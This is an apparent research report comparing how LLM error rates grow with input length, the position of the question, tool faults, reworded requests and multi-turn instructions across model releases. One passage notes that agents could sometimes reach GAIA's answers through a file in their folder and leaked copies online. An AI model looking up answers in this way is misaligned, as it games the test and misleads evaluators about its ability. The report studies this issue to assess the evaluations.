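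Roig's measurements have some weaknesses as multipliers for the effect of input length. For each model and length, the main comparison uses the temperature and hardware with the best overall accuracy, so the baseline and the long-input figure may come from different settings. Some questions also ask for totals or comparisons across all the documents. These get harder as documents are added, so part of the overall multiplier reflects the harder task. For Qwen3 Coder 480B, going from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens multiplied errors on such questions by 5.7, compared with 2.6 on questions about a single document.

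Serving software can also distort the comparison. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.4% of the time on the NVIDIA servers and 14.4% on the AMD ones. Roig suspects that the servers ran different versions of vLLM, the program that serves the model. The fabrication rate on longer input is about 20% higher than the 32,000-token rate on NVIDIA but almost 50% lower than the one on AMD.

### The question itself in the middle

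Liu and colleagues kept the question at the end and moved the fact it asked about, whereas Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the question itself. They took school maths problems from GSM8K, a common test set, and added filler to bring each input to about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, with the problem either in the middle or at the very end. The filler was worked examples of other maths problems, similar problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news articles. They used 50 problems for each combination of length, position and filler.

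Zhang and colleagues ran the same design on older and newer models from four Chinese developers, Xiaomi (MiMo), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek and Moonshot (Kimi). In 64,000-token inputs with worked examples as filler, moving the problem from the end to the middle lowered accuracy by 88 percentage points for MiMo-v2-Flash and by 32 for the newer MiMo-V2.5-Pro. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 34 points, while the newer GLM-5.1 lost none. The DeepSeek and Kimi models lost at most 6 points in either generation.

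All four newer models still lost accuracy at every length when the filler was unanswered problems. The table gives errors out of 50 at 64,000 tokens, with the older model of each pair first.

| Model | Worked examples, end | Worked examples, middle | Multiplier | Unanswered, end | Unanswered, middle | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 2 | 46 | 23 | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0 | 16 | undefined | 8 | 35 | 4.4 |
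| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 5 | 22 | 4.4 | 9 | 33 | 3.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | undefined |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 2 | undefined | 0 | 9 | undefined |
| Kimi k2.5 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

Four of these sixteen multipliers are undefined because the model made no errors with the problem at the end. Five more are calculated by dividing by a single error. For instance, Kimi's multiplier with unanswered problems rises from 10 to 18 in the newer model, K2.6, although K2.6 made fewer errors in both positions. If K2.6 had got one more problem wrong at the end, its multiplier would be 9.

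One error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate between about 0.05% and 11%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that puts the multiplier between 2 and several hundred, even if the error rate estimated from its 12 errors with the task in the middle were exact. With no errors in 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's multiplier with worked examples is therefore probably at least 5, and these results give no upper limit. A tester who expects a baseline error rate of 2% needs about 1,000 problems to see 20 errors.

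Forecasting a model's error rate by multiplying its baseline by its predecessor's ratio also fails when the baseline is zero. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's measured baseline was 0%, so its predecessor's ratio of 23 gives a forecast of 0% errors with the task in the middle of the input, but the model got 32% wrong. For strong models on easy tasks, it's safer to carry over and report the error rate under the condition itself, along with the number of tasks it was measured on.

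### What held between the older and newer models

Differences in percentage points stay defined when the baseline is zero. These are the drops from the end to the middle with unanswered problems, older model first:

| Developer | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo | 76, then 56 | 20, then 44 | 94, then 54 |
| GLM | 26, then 36 | 30, then 40 | 48, then 50 |
| DeepSeek | 14, then 32 | 14, then 16 | 22, then 18 |
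| Kimi | 54, then 20 | 42, then 38 | 36, then 34 |

All 24 measurements show a drop. At 64,000 tokens, the four developers rank in the same order by size of drop in both generations, and three of the four drops changed by no more than 4 points. This is weak evidence of a stable ranking, because the order changed at 8,000 tokens, where Kimi went from the second-largest drop to the smallest. Across the table, the drop shrank from one generation to the next in six cases and grew in six.

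Chance accounts for some of this. When Zhang and colleagues reran DeepSeek-V3.2 with a different random seed, its accuracy with the task in the middle of the longest inputs rose from 76% to 90%, a larger difference than most of the changes between generations of the model. With 50 problems, the margin of error for accuracies near 50% is about 14 points either way.

The pairs aren't equally good comparisons either. MiMo-v2-Flash and GLM-4.7-FlashX are small, fast models, while their counterparts are the developers' flagships. The two large improvements with worked examples came from these pairs, so they may reflect model size as much as progress between releases. DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro and Kimi k2.5 to K2.6 are closer to ordinary upgrades, and at 64,000 tokens their drops hardly changed with either kind of filler. Zhang and colleagues also left the newer models on their default settings,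 so three of them reasoned, visibly or not, before answering, and GLM-5.1 did not. They point out that three of the four use sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the others.

Whether a newer model did better also depended on the task. The researchers repeated the test at 8,000 tokens, with worked examples as filler, on ARC-Challenge, the set of multiple-choice science questions. On the maths problems at that length, MiMo's drop had shrunk from 12 points in the older model to 8 in the newer one. On the science questions it grew from 6 points to 22, and the multiplier rose from 4.0 to 6.5, though the older model made only one baseline error and the newer one two. Kimi's drop on the science questions was 12 points in both generations. The Kimi and DeepSeek models and GLM-5.1 made no errors with the question at the end, so no multiplier can be calculated for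 them.

Unrelated prose, taken from Wikipedia and news articles, lowered accuracy far less than worked examples did. MiMo-v2-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi k2.5 stayed within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, at every length. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points at 64,000 tokens, which may be chance. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model with no newer counterpart in the study, lost about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this filler on the newer models. For MiMo-v2-Flash at 64,000 tokens, moving the problem to the middle lowered accuracy by 88 points among worked examples but did not lower it among news articles, so a single multiplier can't describe the effect of putting the question in the middle.

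Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems when the task was in the middle of the input, compared with 22% when it was at the end, so some models may have been solving the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that what they call sensitivity to position might be confusion between similar questions, at least when the filler consists of unanswered questions.

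That weakens the study as evidence about the middle of a document. Its setup is much closer to pasting twenty customer emails into a prompt, with the request in the tenth, than to uploading a long contract and asking about it at the end.

At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end of the prompt brought all nine models to within 4 points of their end-position accuracy. At 64,000 tokens with worked examples, repetition fully restored that accuracy for MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 but left Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX 10 to 12 points short. Zhang and colleagues treat repetition as a diagnostic and warn against using it as a practical fix. However, their result agrees with Hankache and colleagues' result for repeated instructions, and a team can test repetition on its own model in an afternoon.

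### Developers' own long-context scores

Developers' published scores can't always replace testing, because they may not cover long inputs. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked the official materials for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They looked for seven families of long-context tests and found none in any main results table. DeepSeek reported one such score for its base model, and Zhipu reported three for a smaller stand-in model that it had used to justify a design choice. All four developers led with programming and agent tasks.

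Anthropic's published long-context scores fell sharply between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The system card for Opus 4.6 lists long-context reasoning among the model's strengths. Opus 4.7 followed in April 2026, and Axios, in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), called it "a meaningful upgrade". The score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. But on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find one particular reply among several similar ones in a very long conversation, the score at 256,000 tokens fell from 91.9% to 59.2%. At 1 million tokens it fell from 78.3% to 32.2%, according to All Things How, a technology site that reprints figures from the system card.

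MRCR grades each answer by how closely its text matches the right one, so subtracting the score from 100% gives only an approximate error rate. With that caveat, the effect of going from 256,000 to 1 million tokens is:

| Model | Errors at 256,000 | Errors at 1 million | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 21.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8% | 67.8% | 1.7 |

Applying the older model's multiplier to the newer model's baseline forecasts an error rate of 109%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds instead gives 68%, almost exactly the measured figure. This is the odds formula's best result so far, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the formula does less well elsewhere. In Roig's data, the odds multipliers for GLM 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 are 5.4, 2.3 and 1.3, which vary at least as much as the ordinary multipliers.

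Even a perfect length multiplier would have missed the main change, a fivefold rise in errors at 256,000 tokens. An analyst who assumed that a model that was better at programming would also be better at searching long conversations would have been badly wrong. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a newsletter post, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. If so, the two scores come from different settings as well as different models, and a customer who had been running Opus 4.6 with a small budget might have seen a much smaller drop in score.

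MRCR is also only one kind of long-input task. A customer quoted on Anthropic's release page said Opus 4.7 had the "most consistent long-context performance" of the models it had tested on its own research tasks. A testimonial on a sales page is weak evidence, but it needn't contradict the MRCR score, since research tasks may seldom require finding the third of eight nearly identical replies.

### Why long inputs cause errors

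The explanation with the most detailed measurements behind it is that similar pieces of text compete for the model's attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model decides how much weight each earlier word gets when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1. If *s* is the score of the relevant text and the other scores are *s₁*, *s₂* and so on, then the share for the relevant text is

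**share = e^s / (e^s + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)**

As a made-up example, suppose e^s is 10 and each of 1,000 unrelated words contributes 0.001, for a total of 1. The relevant text then gets 10/11 of the attention, or 91%. Adding two rival statements that look just as relevant, at 10 each, lowers the share to 10/31, or 32%, a much larger drop than the unrelated words caused.

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effect of input length on five small open models with at most 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a sentence giving the secret code of, say, a river, and ended by asking for that code. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, neutral filler such as random words barely lowered accuracy, which stayed at 96% or higher up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was more sentences about secret codes, including some that gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and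 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. The contradictory sentences caused nearly all of this drop. On shorter inputs, accuracy across the five models was 97% to 100% with no contradictory sentences and 25% to 52% with at least one.

Across about 126,000 trials, the share of attention on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance was lost, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed abruptly once the share fell to about 0.35, and the other models had their own thresholds. This would help explain why the same input hardly affects one release but makes the next fail, if one stays just above its threshold and the other falls just below it. However, Liu didn't manipulate attention directly, so the link is a correlation, and nobody has shown the same thresholds in models as large as those companies use.

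Competition from similar text would explain many of the results above. The older models that Zhang and colleagues tested were mostly unaffected by surrounding news articles but made errors when surrounded by similar maths problems. In Chroma's tests, sentences that were similar to the answer but wrong reduced performance more in longer texts. Competition explains less well why Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell 30 points when the surrounding text was unrelated prose.

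Researchers disagree about whether length alone lowers accuracy. In an earlier experiment, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model's attention but numbered the word positions as if it were there. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and they concluded that length alone hurts. Liu reproduced the fall on MMLU questions, but in the secret-code task, hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, and the same filler left visible did not lower it. Liu's interpretation is that the gap in the numbering causes the harm, since models never see such gaps in training. That seems a fair objection for retrieval, but it doesn't settle the question for reasoning, because padding MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59% to 36%.

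Training is another possible cause. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that models neglect the middle of long inputs because training on such inputs rarely teaches them that any position can hold something important. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short segments scattered through inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and report that this largely removed the weakness. If they are right, a developer can fix a position effect by changing the training data, and outsiders could not know in advance whether the next release includes that change.

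Long searches bring another kind of failure. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, had four large open models answer hard questions by searching the web or a collection of documents, with everything they found added to the input. As the input grew, the models increasingly gave up or offered answers they had themselves marked as uncertain, long before they reached the input limit. The length of the input and the share of earlier steps that were fruitless both seem to matter, because these failures were more common when either was higher and the other was similar.

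Telling the models to keep searching hardly helped. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs this way without the extra instruction and 57.8% with it. Summarising the history whenever it reached 32,000 tokens cut that share to 1.4% and the error rate from 66.2% to 51.0%, although 41.6% of the runs then ended without an answer because the model ran out of turns or space. The model and the questions were the same, so a length multiplier measured on such a system also depends on the software that manages its history.

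## Tool use: faults, changed interfaces and tool sets

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a booking system. The developer describes each tool to the model, including its name and input fields. To use a tool, the model writes a request that gives the name and fills in the fields. A surrounding program, often called a scaffold, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The scaffold also controls how many steps the model may take and what happens after an error.

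When a model uses tools, several conditions can vary while the task stays the same. A tool may time out or return half its data. Its provider may rename a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber". Users may word the same request differently, as they do with models that have no tools. A developer may connect five tools or five hundred, or replace the scaffold.

### Three disturbances on 15 models

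Rabanser and colleagues tested the first three of these conditions on six models from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was τ-bench, in which the model acts as an airline's customer-service agent and passes if the bookings database ends up in the right state. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The other, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code.

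To simulate faults, they made 20% of tool calls fail, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate limits. But the code that injected the faults also retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries failed 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so the model received an error on about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, the chance of it receiving any error was about one in five.

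The changed-interface condition renamed fields, changed time formats (14:00:00 became 2:00 PM) and wrapped each response in an extra layer. On GAIA it also altered the question itself, for example by changing its date format and adding "please", so there it overlaps with rewording the question.

GPT-4o reworded each request five times in a casual style, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The meaning was supposed to stay the same, but it sometimes changed. For example, one original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

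Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the site where the researchers publish their results, gives each model's scores averaged over the two benchmarks. A score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

| Condition | Lowest score | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed interface | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reworded request | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures well but remain vulnerable to rewording. The medians support this, although the gap between the best and worst model is about the same for all three conditions. The good result on technical failures is partly due to the automatic retries.

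The newest models were somewhat less sensitive to rewording than older ones, and larger models tended to be more robust. The three vendors had similar overall reliability scores. The benchmark made more difference. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when the request was reworded, while on GAIA several lost a lot. The researchers' explanation is that a τ-bench airline task allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start the model on a different web search, and the error then grows with each step.

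### Converting the scores into error multipliers

The robustness score is a capped ratio of accuracies, so it drops only slightly when a strong model's error rate doubles. For instance, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% gives a score of 0.95.

Princeton HAL's *Robustness on GAIA* lists baseline accuracy next to the scores, which is enough to calculate the multipliers. The table shows eight of its twelve models, identified by their baseline accuracy.

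| Baseline accuracy | Rewording score | Baseline errors | Errors after rewording | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.7% | 0.94 | 25.3% | 29.8% | 1.18 |
| 71.5% | 0.89 | 28.5% | 36.4% | 1.28 |
| 62.4% | 0.87 | 37.6% | 45.7% | 1.22 |
| 50.1% | 0.90 | 49.9% | 54.9% | 1.10 |
| 37.8% | 0.93 | 62.2% | 64.8% | 1.04 |
| 34.7% | 0.60 | 65.3% | 79.2% | 1.21 |
| 28.1% | 0.63 | 71.9% | 82.3% | 1.14 |
| 22.0% | 0.84 | 78.0% | 81.5% | 1.05 |

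The models with 74.7% and 34.7% accuracy have different scores, 0.94 and 0.60, but nearly the same multiplier. A constant multiplier of 1.2 would give them scores of 0.93 and 0.62. The score can therefore rise from one release to the next simply because baseline accuracy improves, which may account for some of the robustness gains that Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA.

The multiplier is also limited by the baseline, since an error rate that starts at 65% can grow by a factor of at most about 1.5. In terms of odds, rewording multiplied errors by about 2.0 for the weaker model and 1.25 for the stronger one. Which model is more sensitive depends on the measure, so an analyst should keep the two accuracies and not just a ratio.

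These twelve results seem to come from an earlier edition of the study, before the researchers found that agents could sometimes reach GAIA's answers. A file in the agent's folder contained the correct answer, some file paths included the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were online. An agent that looks up the answer will be right however the question is worded, so such leaks would hide some of the effect of rewording. The scaffold also failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. Such failures occur with and without rewording, which pushes the multiplier towards 1.

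### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the same tasks

Princeton HAL's τ-bench result pages, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*, cover the same conditions for two models in one OpenAI family. Under baseline conditions, GPT-5.2 (released December 2025) failed 39.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 (released April 2026) failed 20.5%.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 score | GPT-5.2 multiplier | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
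| Faults | 1.000 | 1 or less | 1.000 | 1 or less |
| Changed interface | 0.894 | 1.16 | 0.919 | 1.31 |
| Reworded request | 0.872 | 1.19 | 1.000 | 1 or less |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the score with the changed interface improved while the interface's error multiplier grew, as in the insurer example. GPT-5.2's multiplier would have predicted a 23.8% error rate for GPT-5.5 with the changed interface, but the measured rate was 26.9%. For rewording, the predicted rate would have been 24.5%, but the measured rate was no higher than the 20.5% baseline.

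The difference between 1.16 and 1.31 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5's interface score corresponds to 19 successes in 26 tasks. With one more success its multiplier would have been 1.13, and with one fewer, 1.50. Rewording was slightly worse than the new interface for GPT-5.2 and harmless for GPT-5.5, but this change in order also depends on very few tasks.

The effects varied as much by task as by model release. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the GAIA tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for the model. Combining that figure with the tracker's averages gives the model a rewording score of about 0.90 on GAIA and a multiplier of about 1.17. Rewording therefore raised its errors by about a sixth on web research, though it did no harm on airline tasks. The interface change had a larger effect on τ-bench, where the multiplier was about 1.31, than on GAIA, where it was about 1.07.

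The amount of reasoning may matter too. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* covers the same model with more reasoning effort, in what appears to be an earlier edition of the results. At this setting, the changed interface did not increase errors, but the rewording multiplier was 1.22, about the same as with less reasoning.

An upgrade can also make a model more sensitive to faults and rewording. Claude 3 Haiku got 79.5% of the airline tasks wrong, and neither faults nor rewording increased that rate, according to Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku*. In Princeton HAL's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, the baseline error rate is 57.7%, which faults multiply by 1.14 and rewording by 1.19. The older model already failed so often that its error rate had little room to rise. The comparison also mixes two editions of the study, so it is suggestive at best.

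### Faults that reach the model

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) used a harsher fault test. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Between 15% and 20% of tool calls failed, and the model had to handle the failures itself. Some faults, such as incomplete or outdated data, were harder to notice than a timeout.

Gupta used two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures. Faults lowered Gemini's pass rate by 7.5% with ReAct and by 10% with Reflexion. The agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults with ReAct and from 35 of 52 with Reflexion. These drops in pass rate are larger than most of those that Rabanser and colleagues measured, as expected, since about eight times as many calls returned a fault to the model in Gupta's tests. A multiplier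 for "failing tools" therefore means little unless the failure rate and the scaffold's retry rule are also reported.

Gupta also reworded the requests, adding irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Each model had 160 runs at each level of rewording, half of them with faults.

| Model | Failures, original wording | Failures, reworded | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
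| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |

GPT-4o and Gemini failed almost equally often under rewording. Their multipliers differ only because Gemini had three fewer failures without rewording. Applying Gemini's multiplier to GPT-4o would have predicted 30 failures, but GPT-4o had 18. Assuming that GPT-4o would fail as often under rewording as Gemini did would have been off by one failure.

This is a small study by a single author, and some of its numbers don't fit its design. For example, it reports an 87.5% pass rate for travel tasks with ReAct and no faults. Five tasks, each run twice at three levels of wording, make 30 runs, and 87.5% of 30 is 26.25.

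### Tools that return the wrong answer

A tool can also fail without any error message. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with a tool result that the researchers controlled. In some runs that result was wrong but plausible.

When the four instruction-trained models had the right answer on their own and the tool contradicted it, they kept their answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. The baseline error rate is zero by design, so the useful number is the error rate when the tool contradicts them, 83% to 93%. When the models had been wrong and the tool was right, they accepted its answer 86% to 93% of the time. They therefore mostly followed the tool whether or not it was right.

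The researchers then repeated the test with two other wordings of the instructions, using the same questions and tool results. The share of right answers that a model kept varied by 7 to 15 percentage points between wordings, as much as most of the differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B kept the most right answers with one wording and the fewest with another. No ranking of the models held across all three wordings. Varlamov and colleagues therefore call their stable conclusions "directional rather than rank-based". All four models deferred too much to the tool under every wording, but the wording affected which model deferred most.

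The type of error message also mattered. When a tool reported that the service was unavailable, the best response in this test was usually to decline to answer. Qwen failed to decline 11% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 12% of the time. After a timeout message, Qwen's rate was 57%, 5.2 times as high, while Llama's stayed at 12%. A "permission denied" message raised the rates to 57% for Qwen and 49% for Llama, though not all of Llama's increase was harmful, because some of its answers were correct ones from memory. An analyst who measured the effect of timeouts only on Llama would have concluded that the type of message doesn't matter and missed the large effect on Qwen.

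The newer and larger Llama 3.3 70B kept 21% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong, slightly more than the small models did. But it declined to answer after a tool error only 44% of the time, compared with 74% to 99% for the small models. Varlamov and colleagues ran it once, in a compressed version, so they can't separate the effects of size, release and compression.

### Cosmetic changes on a computer screen

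In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that click and type in a computer's graphical interface, using a set of desktop tasks called OSWorld. They repeated every task three times, then made cosmetic changes to the environment that were irrelevant to the task. In a separate test, they rewrote the instructions to make clear what counted as success.

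| Model | Baseline errors | Errors with cosmetic changes | Multiplier | Multiplier for clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.4% | 43.9% | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.8% | 32.5% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 49.2% | 48.4% | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The cosmetic changes had small effects, and only the effect on Claude was statistically significant. The true effects are probably a little larger, because the researchers reused a baseline run as one of the three runs in the "changed" condition. If that run was typical, the multipliers for the two changed runs alone are about 1.05, 1.14 and 0.98.

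The effect on Claude is easier to see in the share of tasks it solved all three times, which fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Kimi's share started at only 35.7% and hardly changed. The researchers suggest that Kimi was already so inconsistent that further disturbance made little difference.

Clearer instructions reduced errors on all three models, which is unsurprising because the researchers used the scoring scripts to help write the instructions. Removing the randomness from word choice had a less consistent effect on three smaller open models, raising Qwen's error rate by about 5% and lowering those of OpenCUA and UI-TARS by 4% to 5%.

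### Many tools at once

Every connected tool adds a description to the model's input, so a large tool set makes the input longer. Many tools resemble each other, and the model may pick the wrong one or fill in the wrong fields. Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving the model a search function and loading a tool's description only when the model searches for that tool.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an internal test of this feature with large tool sets, on two of its own models. Treating on-demand loading as the reference condition gives these multipliers for loading every tool at the start:

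| Model | Errors, tools loaded on demand | Errors, all tools loaded | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.0% | 51.0% | 1.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.9% | 20.5% | 1.72 |

Here the older model's multiplier would have predicted a 23.3% error rate for Opus 4.5 with all tools loaded, fairly close to the measured 20.5%. Multiplying the odds instead gives 28.6%, which is further off. The gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 8.6, much more than the multiplier did.

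The evidence is limited because Anthropic was promoting the feature and both models are its own. It compares two ways of loading a large tool set, so it doesn't show how errors grow as the number of tools increases, for example from ten to a hundred.

### The software between model and tools

The scaffold can change a model's error rate as much as an upgrade to the model can. In CORE-Bench Hard, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Princeton HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42.2% of the tasks with a scaffold made for the benchmark and 33.3% with a general-purpose one. The model failed 1.15 times as many tasks with the general-purpose scaffold, a difference of four out of 45.

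Both figures were far below what the model could do. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "drastically outperforms" the specialised one with the same model, especially after some grading errors were corrected. The leaderboard's developers declared the benchmark solved within about a week of publishing the first results.

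The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model. In a side experiment, Varlamov and colleagues changed how the software asked for a tool call. When the software named the tool and forced the call into the required format, Llama 3.1 8B got 99.2% of the calls right. When the model was free to choose and format the call itself, it got 32.8% right, and most of its errors were incorrectly filled fields. The same change made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B.

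Companies often replace the scaffold and the model together, because a new release comes with new software features. Comparing error rates before and after the release can't show which change was responsible. Running the old model once with the new scaffold, while the old model is still available, is enough to separate the two effects.

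## Instructions revealed over several turns

People often start a chat with an incomplete request and add the details as they go. Splitting a task over several messages hurts the performance of nearly every model researchers have tested, regardless of who developed it. The size of the effect is less consistent and depends a lot on how it is measured.

### The same task in one message and in pieces

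In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split about 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one school maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first message of the split version asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, the target and the melting rate.

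GPT-4o mini plays the user. In each message it reveals at most one piece of the instructions, choosing the piece that best fits the tested model's last reply. The conversation ends when the tested model gives the right answer or no pieces remain. The tested model is scored on its best answer in the whole conversation, so it gets several attempts, compared with one in the single-message version. This favours the split version, so the real drop is probably larger than the measured one.

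Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each task. The tasks covered Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, table captions and summaries. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the instructions came in pieces over several turns. The average score fell by 39%, and individual models lost between 34% and 50%. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop. Most of the inputs were under 8,000 tokens, so length alone is an unlikely cause.

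A risk analyst needs error rates, and four of the six kinds of task are scored as pass or fail. Averaging those four gives these figures for seven of the models:

| Model | Errors, one message | Errors, in pieces | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4% | 67.4% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.2% | 58.4% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.8% | 49.1% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 40.9% | 5.8 |
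| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 37.0% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.0% | 45.7% | 11.4 |

The 39% figure doesn't show how much the effect varies between models. Error multipliers range from 1.6 to 11.4 across the 15. Applying GPT-4o's multiplier to GPT-4.1 gives a forecast of 35% errors, close to the measured 37%, but a forecast for Claude 3.7 Sonnet based on Claude 3 Haiku's multiplier is 24%, half the measured rate.

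The error rate when instructions are revealed over several turns varies much less. Eleven of the 15 models had a baseline error rate between 4% and 13%, and their error rates rose to between 37% and 50% when the instructions were split across turns. For a new model of similar strength, a forecast of about 45% errors would have been more accurate than one based on any multiplier.

### Lost ability and lost consistency

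Laban and colleagues also asked whether the models had become unable to do the tasks or just less consistent. From a model's ten runs on each task, they measured aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the task across turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell from 83 to 71 out of 100 on its good runs and from 70 to 20 on its bad runs.

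Pass-or-fail scoring exaggerates this contrast. A model that solves a task half the time will usually score 100 on its best run and 0 on its worst, so its aptitude looks perfect. Still, the result shows that most of the new failures are on tasks the model can sometimes solve when the instructions arrive in pieces, which is why Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new chat when a conversation goes wrong.

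Lowering the temperature, which makes the model's word choice less random, didn't help much. At temperature zero, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs was about 3 points when the instructions came in one message and about 30 when they were split over several. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Tests on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new loss as measured against giving the model the same pieces listed in one message. By that measure, the original loss would have been about 36%.

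Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated a user who adds missing details and also, as real users do, corrects details it got wrong earlier and changes the question, for example from finding a restaurant to booking one. The conversation always ends on the original benchmark task, and only the final answer is scored. They used 200 school maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 search questions and 50 programming tasks.

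The table gives error rates for two OpenAI models. Each kind of change happens twice in a conversation, and the last column combines all three kinds.

| Task and model | One message | Details added | Details corrected | Question changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, GPT 5.1 | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 13% | 18% |
| Maths, GPT 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| Database, GPT 5.1 | 28% | 28% | 28% | 41% | 34% |
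| Database, GPT 5.5 | 20% | 24% | 23% | 35% | 29% |
| Search, GPT 5.1 | 51% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 66% |
| Search, GPT 5.5 | 35% | 54% | 39% | 38% | 43% |
| Programming, GPT 5.1 | 28% | 50% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| Programming, GPT 5.5 | 14% | 20% | 10% | 18% | 20% |

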